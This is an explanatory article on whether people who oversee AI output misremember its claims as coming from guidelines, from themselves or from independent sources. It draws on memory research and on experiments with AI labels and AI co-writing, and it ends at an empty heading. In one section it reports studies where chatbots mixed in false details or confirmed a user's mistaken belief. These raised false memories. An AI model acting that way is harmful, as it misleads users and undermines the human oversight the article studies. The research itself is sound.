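# Do people who oversee AI misremember its claims as coming from trusted sources?

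## What is the concern, and how does memory for sources work?

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person remembers a claim but credits it to a source that did not supply it. The error is common and often trivial. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell give the example of a person who tells a joke to the friend they first heard it from. The error matters more when people act on the claim and when the real source deserves less trust than the imagined one. It could therefore matter for people who oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Overseers here are people who read and judge AI output as a task: raters, reviewers, auditors, moderators, and judges of debates between AIs. They may read thousands of AI-written claims and later have to work partly from memory.

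Suppose a reviewer is checking an AI system's answers about medicines, and one answer gives a maximum daily dose that is twice the correct figure. She has a long queue, so she makes a mental note to check the figure and moves on. Three weeks later, another answer gives the same dose. The number looks right to her, she seems to remember reading it in a clinical guideline, and she approves the answer. No experiment has yet followed working overseers through this whole sequence, but each part of it has a counterpart in research on memory.

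### Who could wrongly get the credit

A clinical guideline carries the authority of an expert body. People have traditionally trusted health agencies because they associate them with expertise, professional responsibility and public accountability, according to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*. If the reviewer wrongly remembers a claim as coming from a guideline, they give it that same trust.

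She might instead come to think that she simply knows the dose. This is probably harder to catch. If she cited a guideline, a doubtful colleague could ask for the page, but few people ask themselves for a source when they think they already know something.

A reviewer might also recall that several independent parties agree on a figure, when in fact one AI system gave it three times, or two systems took it from the same faulty web page. Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they are independent, meaning that their errors do not share a cause. Suppose each source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and the reviewer starts with no opinion. One report should bring her to 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1. A second, independent report that agrees multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second report only repeats the first, she should stay at 80%.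 This mistake therefore makes her overconfident even if the AI is as reliable as each of the parties she imagines.

### Remembering a claim and remembering its source

Psychologists distinguish item memory (remembering having encountered something before) from source memory (remembering where it came from). *Neural subnetwork signatures distinguishing source and item memory retrieval* describes an item task as one in which people tell items they have studied from new ones. In a source task, they must also recall a detail from when they studied the item, such as where it appeared.

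People can recognise an item without remembering its source. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that a person can recognise an item from a rather vague memory, whereas naming the source takes a more complete one. Item information also seems to become available earlier. In the experiments they review, researchers varied how long people had to search their memories before answering, and people could tell old items from new ones before they could tell which source an item had. Later reanalyses questioned the first of these results, but a stricter experiment found the same order. It remains open whether the search for the source starts only after recognition is complete or overlaps with it. Either way, a hurried reviewer could recognise a claim while still remembering very little about where they saw it.

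People sometimes forget the source of information almost immediately. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly judged whether a colour word matched a patch of colour. They were then unexpectedly asked the colour of the last patch. They were as likely to choose the colour the word had named as the colour of the patch. They still remembered both colours but had forgotten which came from the word and which from the patch.

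### The source-monitoring framework

The main theory of how people attribute a memory to a source is the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) laid out in detail in *Source Monitoring*. According to the framework, a memory normally carries no label naming its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's qualities. The same process produces both correct and mistaken attributions.

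The qualities that help people infer a memory's source include sensory detail (a voice, a typeface, a colour), place and time, the emotion that went with the event, and traces of the person's own mental work, such as the effort of reasoning something out or forming an image. Memories of things people imagined tend to have more traces of mental work and less sensory detail than memories of things they perceived. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it came from the radio.

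Roughly speaking, people judge where a memory came from by comparing the features they recall with what memories from different sources are usually like, then choosing the source that fits. Johnson and Mitchell describe this as mostly quick and unreflective, but say people can check more slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a man may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town. *Source memory for advertisements* notes that when people remember too little to identify the source, they may choose whichever one seems most plausible for the content, which psychologists call source guessing.

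In the dose example, the reviewer's memory of the AI's answer would probably contain a figure, some medical vocabulary and a confident sentence on a screen. A guideline she read on the same screen would leave much the same memory. If she has forgotten even those details, a different error is possible under the framework, because people may attribute a thought to general knowledge when they don't remember who it came from, or when or where they encountered it. This is one way an AI's claim could become something the reviewer believes she always knew.

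The reviewer knew at the time that she was reading an AI, but knowing the source while reading does not mean she stored it with the claim. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* summarises research in which people take account of how reliable a source is when they form a belief, yet do not attach the source to the belief. They infer the source afterwards from what they remember and from assumptions about where such a belief would come from.

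### Why people lose the source

Similar sources are the most obvious cause of source confusion. In *Who Said What?* (Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues, 2024), 102 students and university staff played police interviewers. They watched five women of similar age describe the same nightclub assault in videos of about two minutes each. Each woman gave four details that the others did not. After five minutes of number puzzles, participants who had only watched the videos answered 83% of the multiple-choice questions about those details correctly, but they got both the detail and the witness right only 38% of the time. If that is a share of all the questions, as the paper's totals suggest, they named the right witness for a little under half of the details they knew, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing.

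Participants' own sense of their memories did little to help them catch mistakes. When they named the wrong witness, they called the answer a guess less than half of the time. Otherwise, they said they remembered the source or just knew it.

How far this applies to AI output depends on how similar the sources look. A chatbot window and a printed guideline are easier to tell apart than five young women describing one crime. Sources may well be harder to tell apart in a review tool that shows model answers, reference extracts and colleagues' comments in one typeface. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) notes that the framework implies the same for people who write with AI, since the more their text resembles the machine's, the fewer cues they have to separate the two.

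Divided attention is another cause, though the evidence for it is more mixed. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites work finding that poor attention during reading generally harms source memory more than recognition. But when Hanway and colleagues had half of their participants write follow-up questions while they watched, memory for the details fell from 83% to 77%, with no reliable effect on how well participants named the witness. Source scores were already poor, which left less room for a drop, and the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

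*Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989) demonstrates this more clearly. Students read aloud a list of names and were then told that none of the people on it were famous. Next, they judged whether each name in a longer, mixed list was famous. Anyone who remembered a name from the first list could be certain that it was not. Students who had read the first list with full attention called 19% of the old names famous, against 31% of new non-famous names. Students who had been listening for runs of odd digits while they read showed the reverse, calling 27% of the old names famous and 17% of the new non-famous ones. The old names were still familiar to the distracted students, but they could not remember where they had read them.

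The reversal also appeared when the students read the names without distraction but were distracted while judging fame. They called 28% of old names famous and 14% of new ones. This may be the more worrying result for an overseer, since it suggests that careful reading is not enough if the later decision is rushed. However, the students read names rather than factual claims, and they were undergraduates with nothing at stake.

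Delay is another established cause of source errors, which *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* lists along with similar sources and repeated experience. Jacoby and colleagues report that a longer gap before the fame test can act much as distraction does. But in *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience*, people recalled fewer items after a long delay, while the items they did recall kept their contextual quality fairly well, so delay does not always remove the source and leave the content. Overseers will therefore entirely forget many of the claims they read, and the concern is about the claims they remember without the source, since forgotten claims can't mislead them through memory.

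### Four links

For the concern to be real, four things have to happen to the same claim:

1. **The source is lost.** The overseer no longer remembers that the claim came from an AI, or never took it in.
2. **The claim survives.** It stays in memory, or at least feels familiar and believable when it turns up again. Repetition may help it along, through what psychologists call the illusory truth effect.
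3. **The credit goes to a trusted source.** The overseer puts the claim down to an expert or institution, to their own knowledge, or to several independent parties. "I don't know where I read that" is a loss of source memory without this further mistake.
4. **A later judgement changes.** The overseer approves, rates or decides something differently as a result.

The risk for any one claim is the chance of the first link times the chance of each later link, given the ones before it. If each link held half the time, one claim in sixteen would pass through all four links. That would be a lot for someone who reads thousands of claims, but a small experiment could easily miss it. The sections below give the evidence for each link.

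The first three links can occur together in a damaged memory. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes a man with amnesia since childhood who learned new abbreviations from a researcher and remembered them for years. When asked how he knew them, he described plausible occasions that had never happened. Five years later, he credited half of the abbreviations to another scientist on the project, who had attended none of the training sessions. Healthy overseers will do this far less, but the case shows that a person can remember a fact and still misremember who taught it to them.

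The fourth link needs its own evidence. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors read the transcript of a sexual assault trial and then discussed it by text with two scripted jurors, who introduced four false details. When both scripted jurors gave the same details favouring the prosecution, participants later misattributed 27% of the false items to the trial itself, a highly trusted source, compared with 13% when the details favoured the defence. Yet the two groups' views of the defendant's guilt and the complainant's credibility did not differ measurably. The estimated difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.29, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. The false details were also only four among many facts of the case, whereas with a wrong dose, the remembered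 detail more or less is the judgement.

### When the error matters

Misremembering an AI's claim as coming from a trusted source makes overseers less accurate if the AI is less reliable on the point than that source, which is not always the case. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing skin cancer, at least when the doctors were generalists. It also cites studies that found chatbots' advice on eye disease, urology and nutrition somewhat less accurate, and notes that the systems keep improving. Where an AI is more reliable than a guideline, a reviewer who mistakes the AI's claim for the guideline's will, if anything, trust it too little. However, an AI's average record is not quite the right comparison, because overseers often see answers that someone has already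 flagged as doubtful, and those are likely to be wrong more often than the rest.

Misremembering the source weakens accountability even when the claim is true. If the reviewer writes "per the guideline" in her notes, she attributes to a public body a statement it never made. If the developer later finds the fault that produced the dose, nobody can trace which approvals relied on that dose. Her approval of the second answer also counts as a human check on the AI, although its only evidence is the AI's first answer.

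Philosophers disagree about whether she is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten defeat, in which a person has a reason to doubt a belief, keeps the belief and forgets the reason. Some philosophers hold that forgetting cannot make a belief more justified, which one of them sums up as "garbage in, garbage out". Others reply that a person who knows she is generally careful, and has no remaining reason for doubt, does nothing unreasonable by continuing to believe. If they are right, the reviewer is not being careless when she approves the wrong dose, and telling her to take more care at that moment would help only if she could still recover some memory of her original doubt.

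## Do readers remember that a claim came from an AI?

The reviewer in the dose example can mistake an AI's claim for a guideline's only if she doesn't remember where she first read it. In two experiments published in 2026, participants were poor at remembering that an AI had written what they read. But they were internet users reading trivia or nutrition advice, and many of them may have never noticed the source rather than forgotten it.

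### Trivia from six websites

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people sort online claims into AI-written and human-written without being prompted. They asked 101 native German speakers aged 18 to 50 to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, as on ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, as on Wikipedia. Nobody pointed out this difference to them. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites.

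The researchers randomly assigned statements to websites for each participant, so the wording of a statement gave no clue to its source. They also picked statements that most people would be unsure about, so that participants could not work out the source by judging whether a statement was true. After a filler task, participants took a surprise test that mixed the 84 statements they had seen with 42 new ones. For each statement, they answered "new" or chose the website where they thought they had seen it.

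Social psychologists use the same design to find out whether people sort speakers by gender or age. If people remember a source's category, they should confuse that source only with others in the same category. For example, someone who remembers that a claim about volleyball came from a chatbot, but forgets that it was ChatGPT, might answer Gemini but would not answer Wikipedia.

### Separating memory from guessing

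Counting such mistakes cannot separate memory from guessing. A participant who remembers no sources and always guesses a human-written site would correctly classify every human-written statement she recognises, so she would seem to remember human authors perfectly. Metzger and colleagues therefore used a multinomial processing tree model, which estimates the probabilities of remembering and guessing separately.

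The model follows a statement through a series of forks. Take one that appeared on an AI website:

1. The participant recognises it as old with probability *D*.
2. If she recognises it, she remembers the exact website with probability *c* and answers correctly.
3. If she has forgotten the website, she may still remember that it was an AI site, with probability *d*. She then picks one of the three AI sites and is right a third of the time.
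4. If she has forgotten the category too, she guesses. She guesses an AI site with probability *a* and a human-written site with probability 1 − *a*, and again picks one of three.
5. If she did not recognise the statement in the first place, she guesses that it is old with probability *b* and then guesses a website as in step 4. Otherwise she answers "new".

Multiplying along each branch, and adding up the branches that end in the same answer, gives the probability of every possible answer to a statement from an AI site:

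- the right website: *Dc* + ⅓[*D*(1 − *c*)(*d* + (1 − *d*)*a*) + (1 − *D*)*ba*]
- another AI website: ⅔[*D*(1 − *c*)(*d* + (1 − *d*)*a*) + (1 − *D*)*ba*]
- a human-written website: *D*(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) + (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *a*)
- "new": (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*)

The tree for statements from human-written sites has the same shape, but with its own values of *c* and *d* and with *a* and 1 − *a* swapped. The tree for new statements is simpler. The participant identifies the statement as new with probability *D*, and otherwise guesses as in step 5.

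The new statements help separate memory from guessing. Participants had not seen them before, so anyone who names a website for one must be guessing, and the split between AI and human-written sites shows which way people lean when they guess. If the answers for old statements from AI sites split the same way, participants remembered nothing about their source. Choosing the right category more often than guessing would predict suggests memory for the category, and choosing the exact site more often than guessing would predict suggests memory for the site. Metzger and colleagues fitted the model by finding the values that made the observed answers most probable.

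| What the participant does | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises an old statement, or identifies a new one as new (*D*) | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Remembers the exact website, AI sites (*c*) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Remembers the exact website, human-written sites (*c*) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Remembers only the category, AI sites (*d*) | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Remembers only the category, human-written sites (*d*) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
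| Guesses that an unrecognised statement is old (*b*) | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Guesses an AI site when the source is forgotten (*a*) | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Participants remembered the statements well but hardly remembered their sources. These estimates imply that they attributed a statement from an AI site to the correct site about 16% of the time, to another AI site 30% of the time, and to a human-written site 43% of the time, and called it new about 12% of the time. They therefore attributed nearly half of the AI-written statements they thought they had seen before to a human-written site.

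This result does not establish misattribution on a large scale, because the test did not let people answer "I don't know where I saw this". Those who had forgotten the source had to pick a site, whereas a reviewer at work can usually leave the question open. They had forgotten the source and remembered the claim, which are the first two links. But the estimate of 0.51 means that they picked AI and human-written sites about equally often, so they showed no tendency to credit humans.

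The estimate of 0.00 is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.06, so participants could have remembered that an AI was the source for roughly one in ten of the statements whose exact website they had forgotten. The results don't establish that people remember human authorship better, either. The estimate for human-written sites, 0.12, is reliably above zero, but the difference between the two estimates is only about one and a half times the standard error of that difference. Metzger and colleagues also pooled everyone's answers, so if people differ much in how well they remember sources, the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

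Metzger and colleagues add that participants barely remembered the individual websites either, so they may have paid no attention to sources of any kind. The pub quiz story gave them a reason to learn facts but not to learn where the facts came from. If so, the result is little evidence about AI in particular. *Source memory for advertisements* also describes source memory as "rather poor" in an experiment that compared trustworthy, untrustworthy and unspecified sources of advertising claims. Participants remembered a trustworthy source better than an unspecified one, but an untrustworthy source had no reliable advantage. This suggests that distrust of AI may not be enough to make people remember that a claim came from AI.

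### A one-line note under a text

The websites in the trivia experiment carried no explicit AI label, but König and colleagues used one. They gave 774 German adults one short text each about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. Of the participants, 383 saw a note directly below the text that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The other 391 saw no note.

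Participants then rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read, and answered whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Those who answered yes were asked for the source. Of the 383 people who were shown the note, 159 answered yes and 135 named ChatGPT or AI in general. The paper counts all 159, or 41.5%, as having correctly identified the source. But 24 of them did not name an AI, so the correct share is 135 out of 383, or 35%.

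Most of those 24 answers are uninformative. Ten people typed nonsense, four left the box empty, and nine wrote that they did not know or remember. Those nine answers aren't good evidence that people noticed a source and then forgot it, because seven people in the other group wrote the same about a note that did not exist.

The last of the 24 named a university. In the group without the note, three more people named a university or a scientific text. So almost nobody in this experiment credited a trusted source in place of the AI. This is only weak evidence against the third link, because König and colleagues asked for a name only if a participant said that the text mentioned its author. They didn't ask the 224 people who had the note but said that there was none whom they would have credited.

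The WhatsApp messages show that a source can also be lost when people who know it leave it out of what they pass on. The paper's discussion puts the share of people who noticed the note and passed the information on at only 3%, or 17 of 569 messages. Since 569 is 73.5% of the whole sample, it appears to include people who never saw the note. If all 17 mentions came from the 135 people who named an AI, and those people wrote messages as often as everyone else, about 17% of their messages mentioned it. Most people who knew would still have left the AI out. Their friends would have received nutrition advice with no sign that an AI had written it, so they would have no memory of the source to test. The same could happen when a reviewer summarises an AI's answer for a colleague.

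### Not noticing and forgetting

People who never read the note and people who read it but forgot it will both say that there was no source. These failures need different remedies, because a more prominent label helps people notice it but does not ensure that they remember it. König and colleagues asked only once, at the end, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

A comparison with another experiment suggests that most of their participants did not notice. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument about a public policy. One group learned before reading that the text came from an "expert AI model", and chose a number from 1 to 10 to select the model. Afterwards, 94.6% of that group identified the text as AI-written. This figure may be slightly too high, because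 the check described in the appendix also passed people who had not wondered about the author until asked.

Guessing explains little of that score. In a group that saw no label, 31% thought an AI had written the text, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. If a share *r* of the labelled group still knew the source and everyone else answered "AI" as often as the unlabelled group did, then *r* + 0.31(1 − *r*) = 0.946, so *r* is about 92%.

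Participants in both experiments answered soon after reading, so if knowledge of AI authorship faded that quickly, Gallegos and colleagues' participants should have lost it too. The comparison is rough, because König and colleagues asked an open question, whereas Gallegos and colleagues offered "AI" and "human" as answers, which is easier. But the wording of the question alone can't easily explain a gap between 35% and about 92%, and many readers probably missed the line at the bottom of the page.

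Some readers do notice such lines. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, put an almost identical sentence and a small "AI" icon at the end of a news article about universal basic income. Among 3,861 British adults, those shown the label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, so some of them must have noticed it. If only 35% did, as in the German experiment, and nobody else changed their rating, then those who noticed must have lowered theirs by almost half a point on average. The half point only illustrates how a small average effect can include a larger effect on some readers, because the 35% comes from another country and topic.

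To make sure participants knew the source, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, named ChatGPT or a human author at the top of an article and repeated the name twice in bold in the instructions. Eye tracking can show more directly whether readers look at a label, and *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) applies it to people reading AI-assisted news. Recording where readers look and then testing their memory would distinguish people who never saw a label from those who saw it and forgot.

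König and colleagues suggest two reasons why their readers may have ignored the source. Participants knew only that questions about the text would follow, so they may have concentrated on its content. Each also read only one text, and people may check sources mainly when two texts disagree. The odds of naming the AI were about 14% higher for each extra year of education and about 15% higher for each extra correct answer on a nutrition quiz.

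Most overseers are in a better position to notice that they are reading AI output. A rater whose queue contains only AI answers knows this without a label. The German result applies more to a moderator or auditor who reads mixed material in which only some passages carry a small AI label. For the rater, the difficulty starts when she sees a claim again outside the queue and has to remember where she first read it. The trivia experiment is closer to that situation, although its participants had no reason to think of the sources as AI or human.

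Misremembering an AI's claim as an expert's may not change people's opinions much if they believe an AI as readily as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues found that their texts shifted support for a policy by 9.4 points out of 100 with an AI label, 9.4 with no label and 10.7 when readers thought a human expert had written them. The differences were not statistically significant. Spearing and colleagues' misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics also influenced readers' reasoning regardless of the named author.

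But the two experiments measured opinions about policy among people who had no duty to treat the AI differently, whereas overseers often have that duty. The reviewer in the dose example would look up a figure that she knew came from an AI, but might not look up one that she thought she had read in a guideline, even if she found both equally believable.

### When an AI's addition seems to come from the original

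In the experiments so far, participants had to say who wrote a text. Other studies test whether people misremember something an AI told them as part of an article they read or an event they saw. This is closer to the third link, because people attribute the AI's claim to the wrong source.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI-generated summary of it, some discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots were honest, and the rest mixed false points with true ones. Participants then answered yes, no or unsure to whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*).

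People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted more false points as true than any other group. The effect of a misleading summary is less certain. The paper's abstract reports that it increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 participants in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference between the chatbot and the summary matters for oversight because most reviewing is more like reading a summary than chatting.

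The results bear directly on the common task of checking an AI's account of a document against the document itself. A reviewer who believes that the AI's addition was in the original has credited the AI's claim to the source she was supposed to check it against. But a participant who answered "yes" in this test may not have misremembered the source. She might have remembered that the chatbot mentioned the point and answered "yes" because she trusted its account of the article. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would also have had to ask whether the chatbot had mentioned the point. People in the misleading chatbot group were also the least confident in their memories, so some of them may have suspected that something was wrong.

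*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) leaves the same ambiguity. Participants watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it. In one exchange, a participant mistakenly believed that the robbers, who had come on foot, had come by car. The chatbot confirmed this and elaborated on why it mattered. Participants may later have confused the conversation with the video, or they may have decided that the chatbot was right.

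This experiment tested its 200 participants' memory immediately and again a week later. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* reports that people whom the chatbot interviewed initially formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and that the number was the same after a week. This supports the second link, because the false memories the AI had suggested persisted. It does not settle the first link, because those memories were about what happened in the video, not who had mentioned the car.

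No published experiment seems to have given people clearly labelled AI claims to read, confirmed that they noticed the label, and asked days later where each claim came from. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 92% of participants knew the source when asked within minutes. Source memory ordinarily gets worse with time, so that figure should be an upper limit, but we don't know how far it would fall over the three weeks in the dose example. *The AI Memory Gap* tested source memory after a week, but for work that participants had produced themselves, with or without an AI's help.

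## Do people who work with an AI remember which parts were the AI's?

The reviewer in the dose example only reads the AI's answers, but many overseers also write. An auditor may turn an AI's list of suspected faults into a report, and a moderator may rewrite an AI's summary for a colleague. Because they have worked on the AI's claims, they might later credit those claims to themselves. In the closest experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot usually credited themselves with an AI's idea if they had written it up in their own words.

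### Claiming other people's ideas

People sometimes remember someone else's idea as their own, an error psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the classic experiment in 1989, and The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's description of it. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories. Each student then tried to list only her own examples, and afterwards tried to think of examples that nobody had mentioned. Three quarters listed at least one of someone else's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new.

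Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the error rate in these experiments at only 3% to 9% of cases. The figures are compatible, because small risks add up over many answers. A student with an 8% chance of error on each of 16 answers, for example, would have about a 74% chance of making at least one error.

Some of the students may have known they were giving someone else's answer. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) points out that Brown and Murphy required everyone to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so students who ran out had to write something. Hollins and colleagues removed this requirement. In one experiment, pairs of people took turns naming things such as fruits and sports. Later they wrote down whatever they remembered in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's.

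After a day, the 19 people who completed that experiment credited their partner with 6.3% of the answers they recalled that were their own, and credited themselves with 9.4% of those that were their partner's. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically reliable, which counts against the view that people claim ideas out of vanity. They seem to lose track of the source, which can lead to errors in either direction.

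People also plagiarise from computers. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and later plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The task was also different, so the result does not show that people plagiarise more from machines than from other people.

### The generation effect

People remember words better if they produce them than if they only read them. Slamecka and Graf (1978) showed this in *The Generation Effect* with 24 students and 100 word pairs. Half of the students read complete pairs such as "rapid–fast". The others saw "rapid–f" and a rule, here "synonym", and had to supply "fast". Those who supplied the words later recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers.

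In a second experiment, 12 students did both tasks and then said, for each word they recognised, whether they had produced it or read it. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests they had some memory of which words they had produced, but they still got about a quarter of the sources wrong in a single session.

The generation effect suggests that an overseer will remember her own additions to a document better than the AI's text around them. But she could still mistake the AI's text for her own if her work on it left similar traces in memory, as editing can.

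### Improving someone else's idea

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested what happens when people work on someone else's idea. Students in groups of four took turns suggesting unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each student then wrote three improvements to each idea in one set of the group's ideas. They only rated the ideas in a second set, for how easy they were to imagine and how effective they would be, and did not return to the rest. A week later, the researchers asked the students to list their own original ideas without guessing.

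The 27 students who finished the experiment each wrongly claimed an average of 0.3 ideas that they had not returned to, 0.5 that they had rated and about 1.4 that they had improved. They also correctly recalled about 2.4 of their own improved ideas, so more than a third of the improved ideas they claimed were someone else's. In a second experiment, with 29 students and more realistic problems, the average numbers of wrongly claimed ideas were 0.6, 0.7 and 1.6. In both experiments, improving an idea reliably increased plagiarism, but rating it did not.

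Perfect and Stark explain the result with the source-monitoring framework. Improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, so a person who remembers the work may conclude that she invented the idea. Several findings support this. Students plagiarised just as often when they had improved the idea for an elderly person's use as for their own, so the effect didn't depend on making the idea personally relevant. In earlier studies that Perfect and Stark review, people who imagined an idea after someone else had improved it did not plagiarise it more than usual. The act of improving an idea therefore seems to matter more than the richness of the improved idea.

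Those earlier studies also suggest that the error is hard to prevent. People still made it when researchers paid them to avoid it, and they made it no less often when they thought their partner was a novice in the subject than when they thought the partner was an expert. An overseer who distrusts an AI might therefore be just as likely as one who trusts it to claim, as her own, an AI's idea that she has improved.

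### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested people's memory of work they had done with generative AI in *The AI Memory Gap*. They recruited 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant suggested five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They first gave each idea as one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

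Participants produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, with the chatbot locked. For the other half, they had to paste text from the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and could edit it only by deleting parts. Participants therefore wrote the sentences for some of the AI's ideas, and the AI wrote the sentences for some of theirs.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, without the original keywords. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", and whether they had come up with the sentence itself on their own or with AI support. They also rated their confidence in both answers. Only 18 participants had guessed that the researchers would test their memory of the earlier work.

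The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates of how often participants named the source correctly:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

When participants had written up an AI's ideas themselves, they claimed 62% of those ideas as their own, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. This is the most direct evidence so far for the third link, in which a person credits an AI's contribution to a source she trusts. In the trivia experiment, by contrast, people who had forgotten the source picked AI and human websites about equally often.

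Whether participants claimed an idea as their own depended about as much on who wrote the sentence as on who came up with the idea. They were on average 35 percentage points more likely to claim an idea if they had written the sentence, and 37 points more likely if the idea was theirs. Many may have recognised a sentence as theirs and assumed the idea was too.

That assumption would also have produced correct answers whenever the idea and the sentence had the same source, so the scores of 92.4% and 79.3% may overstate how much people remembered. Zindulka and colleagues recommend doing a piece of work either entirely alone or entirely with AI, arguing that people then remember its source better. But if people were mostly assuming a single source, following this advice would make their answers more accurate without improving their memory.

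Participants may also have disagreed with the researchers about what counted as the idea. One participant took the words "resilient infrastructure" from the chatbot, wrote a sentence about roads, buildings and utilities that could withstand floods, storms and heatwaves, and could reasonably have felt that the resulting idea was partly their own. Participants could also have typed their own idea into the chatbot and pasted it back, and the researchers would have counted it as made with AI. The 62% therefore probably includes some defensible claims of authorship as well as memory errors.

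To separate memory from guessing, the researchers fitted a multinomial processing tree model, as Metzger and colleagues did for the trivia statements. When participants recognised a piece of work, the probability that they remembered the source was 0.39 for the idea and 0.62 for the sentence. When they had forgotten the source, they guessed "with AI support" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences, so they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences.

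By these estimates, a participant who recognised a piece of work would claim an AI's idea as their own with a probability of (1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.43), or about 35%, and an AI's sentence with a probability of (1 − 0.62) × (1 − 0.60), or about 15%. These are averages over all the work, so they don't show the effect of writing an idea up. At the average guessing rate, even someone who remembered nothing would answer correctly for 43% of the AI's ideas, more than the 37.7% in the table.

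The researchers suggest that participants leaned towards crediting ideas to themselves because an idea feels like a thought and has little sensory detail, and towards crediting sentences to the AI because a fluent sentence resembles a chatbot's output. The test also displayed the sentences but not the ideas, so participants had more clues to who wrote the sentences. Of the participants, 58% said that style, such as tone, grammar or British spelling, sometimes helped them decide. They may therefore have identified the source of some sentences correctly by recognising the AI's style rather than by remembering who wrote them.

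AI help also made people more likely to forget they had worked on a sentence at all. They remembered working on about 98% of the sentences they had produced entirely alone, but only 88% of those for which the AI had supplied both the idea and the text. The generation effect predicts this. This forgetting also slightly reduces the risk of misattribution, because people can't claim an idea as their own if they have forgotten it.

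Participants also made the opposite mistake. They said they remembered working on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had seen before, even though each of those sentences contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean" kelp. An overseer might similarly believe she has checked a claim when she has only checked others on the same subject.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

Participants remained confident about the source of an idea even when they were often wrong. Their accuracy fell from 92% when they had done everything themselves to 38% when they had written up an AI's idea, but their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80 out of 100.

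At the end of the experiment, participants estimated how many sources they had named correctly. Their estimates were on average 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences. These percentages are relative, so a person who named the correct source for 70% of the ideas would typically have estimated about 78%. People who gave themselves higher estimates for ideas were not reliably better at naming where the ideas came from.

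For AI ideas that participants had written up themselves, their confidence seemed unrelated to whether their answers were right. The correlation was −0.09, with slightly higher confidence in wrong answers, but it pools the answers of people who were generally confident with those of people who were not. In a model that allowed for such differences, confidence was 0.8 points higher for correct answers, which was indistinguishable from zero.

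Confidence was more useful in other conditions. When participants had produced both the idea and the sentence on their own, they were about 11 points more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. For the sources of sentences, the gap was 6 to 11 points in every condition. An overseer's confidence may therefore help her judge who wrote a passage, but it is a poor guide to whose finding the passage reports.

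### False details from a chatbot

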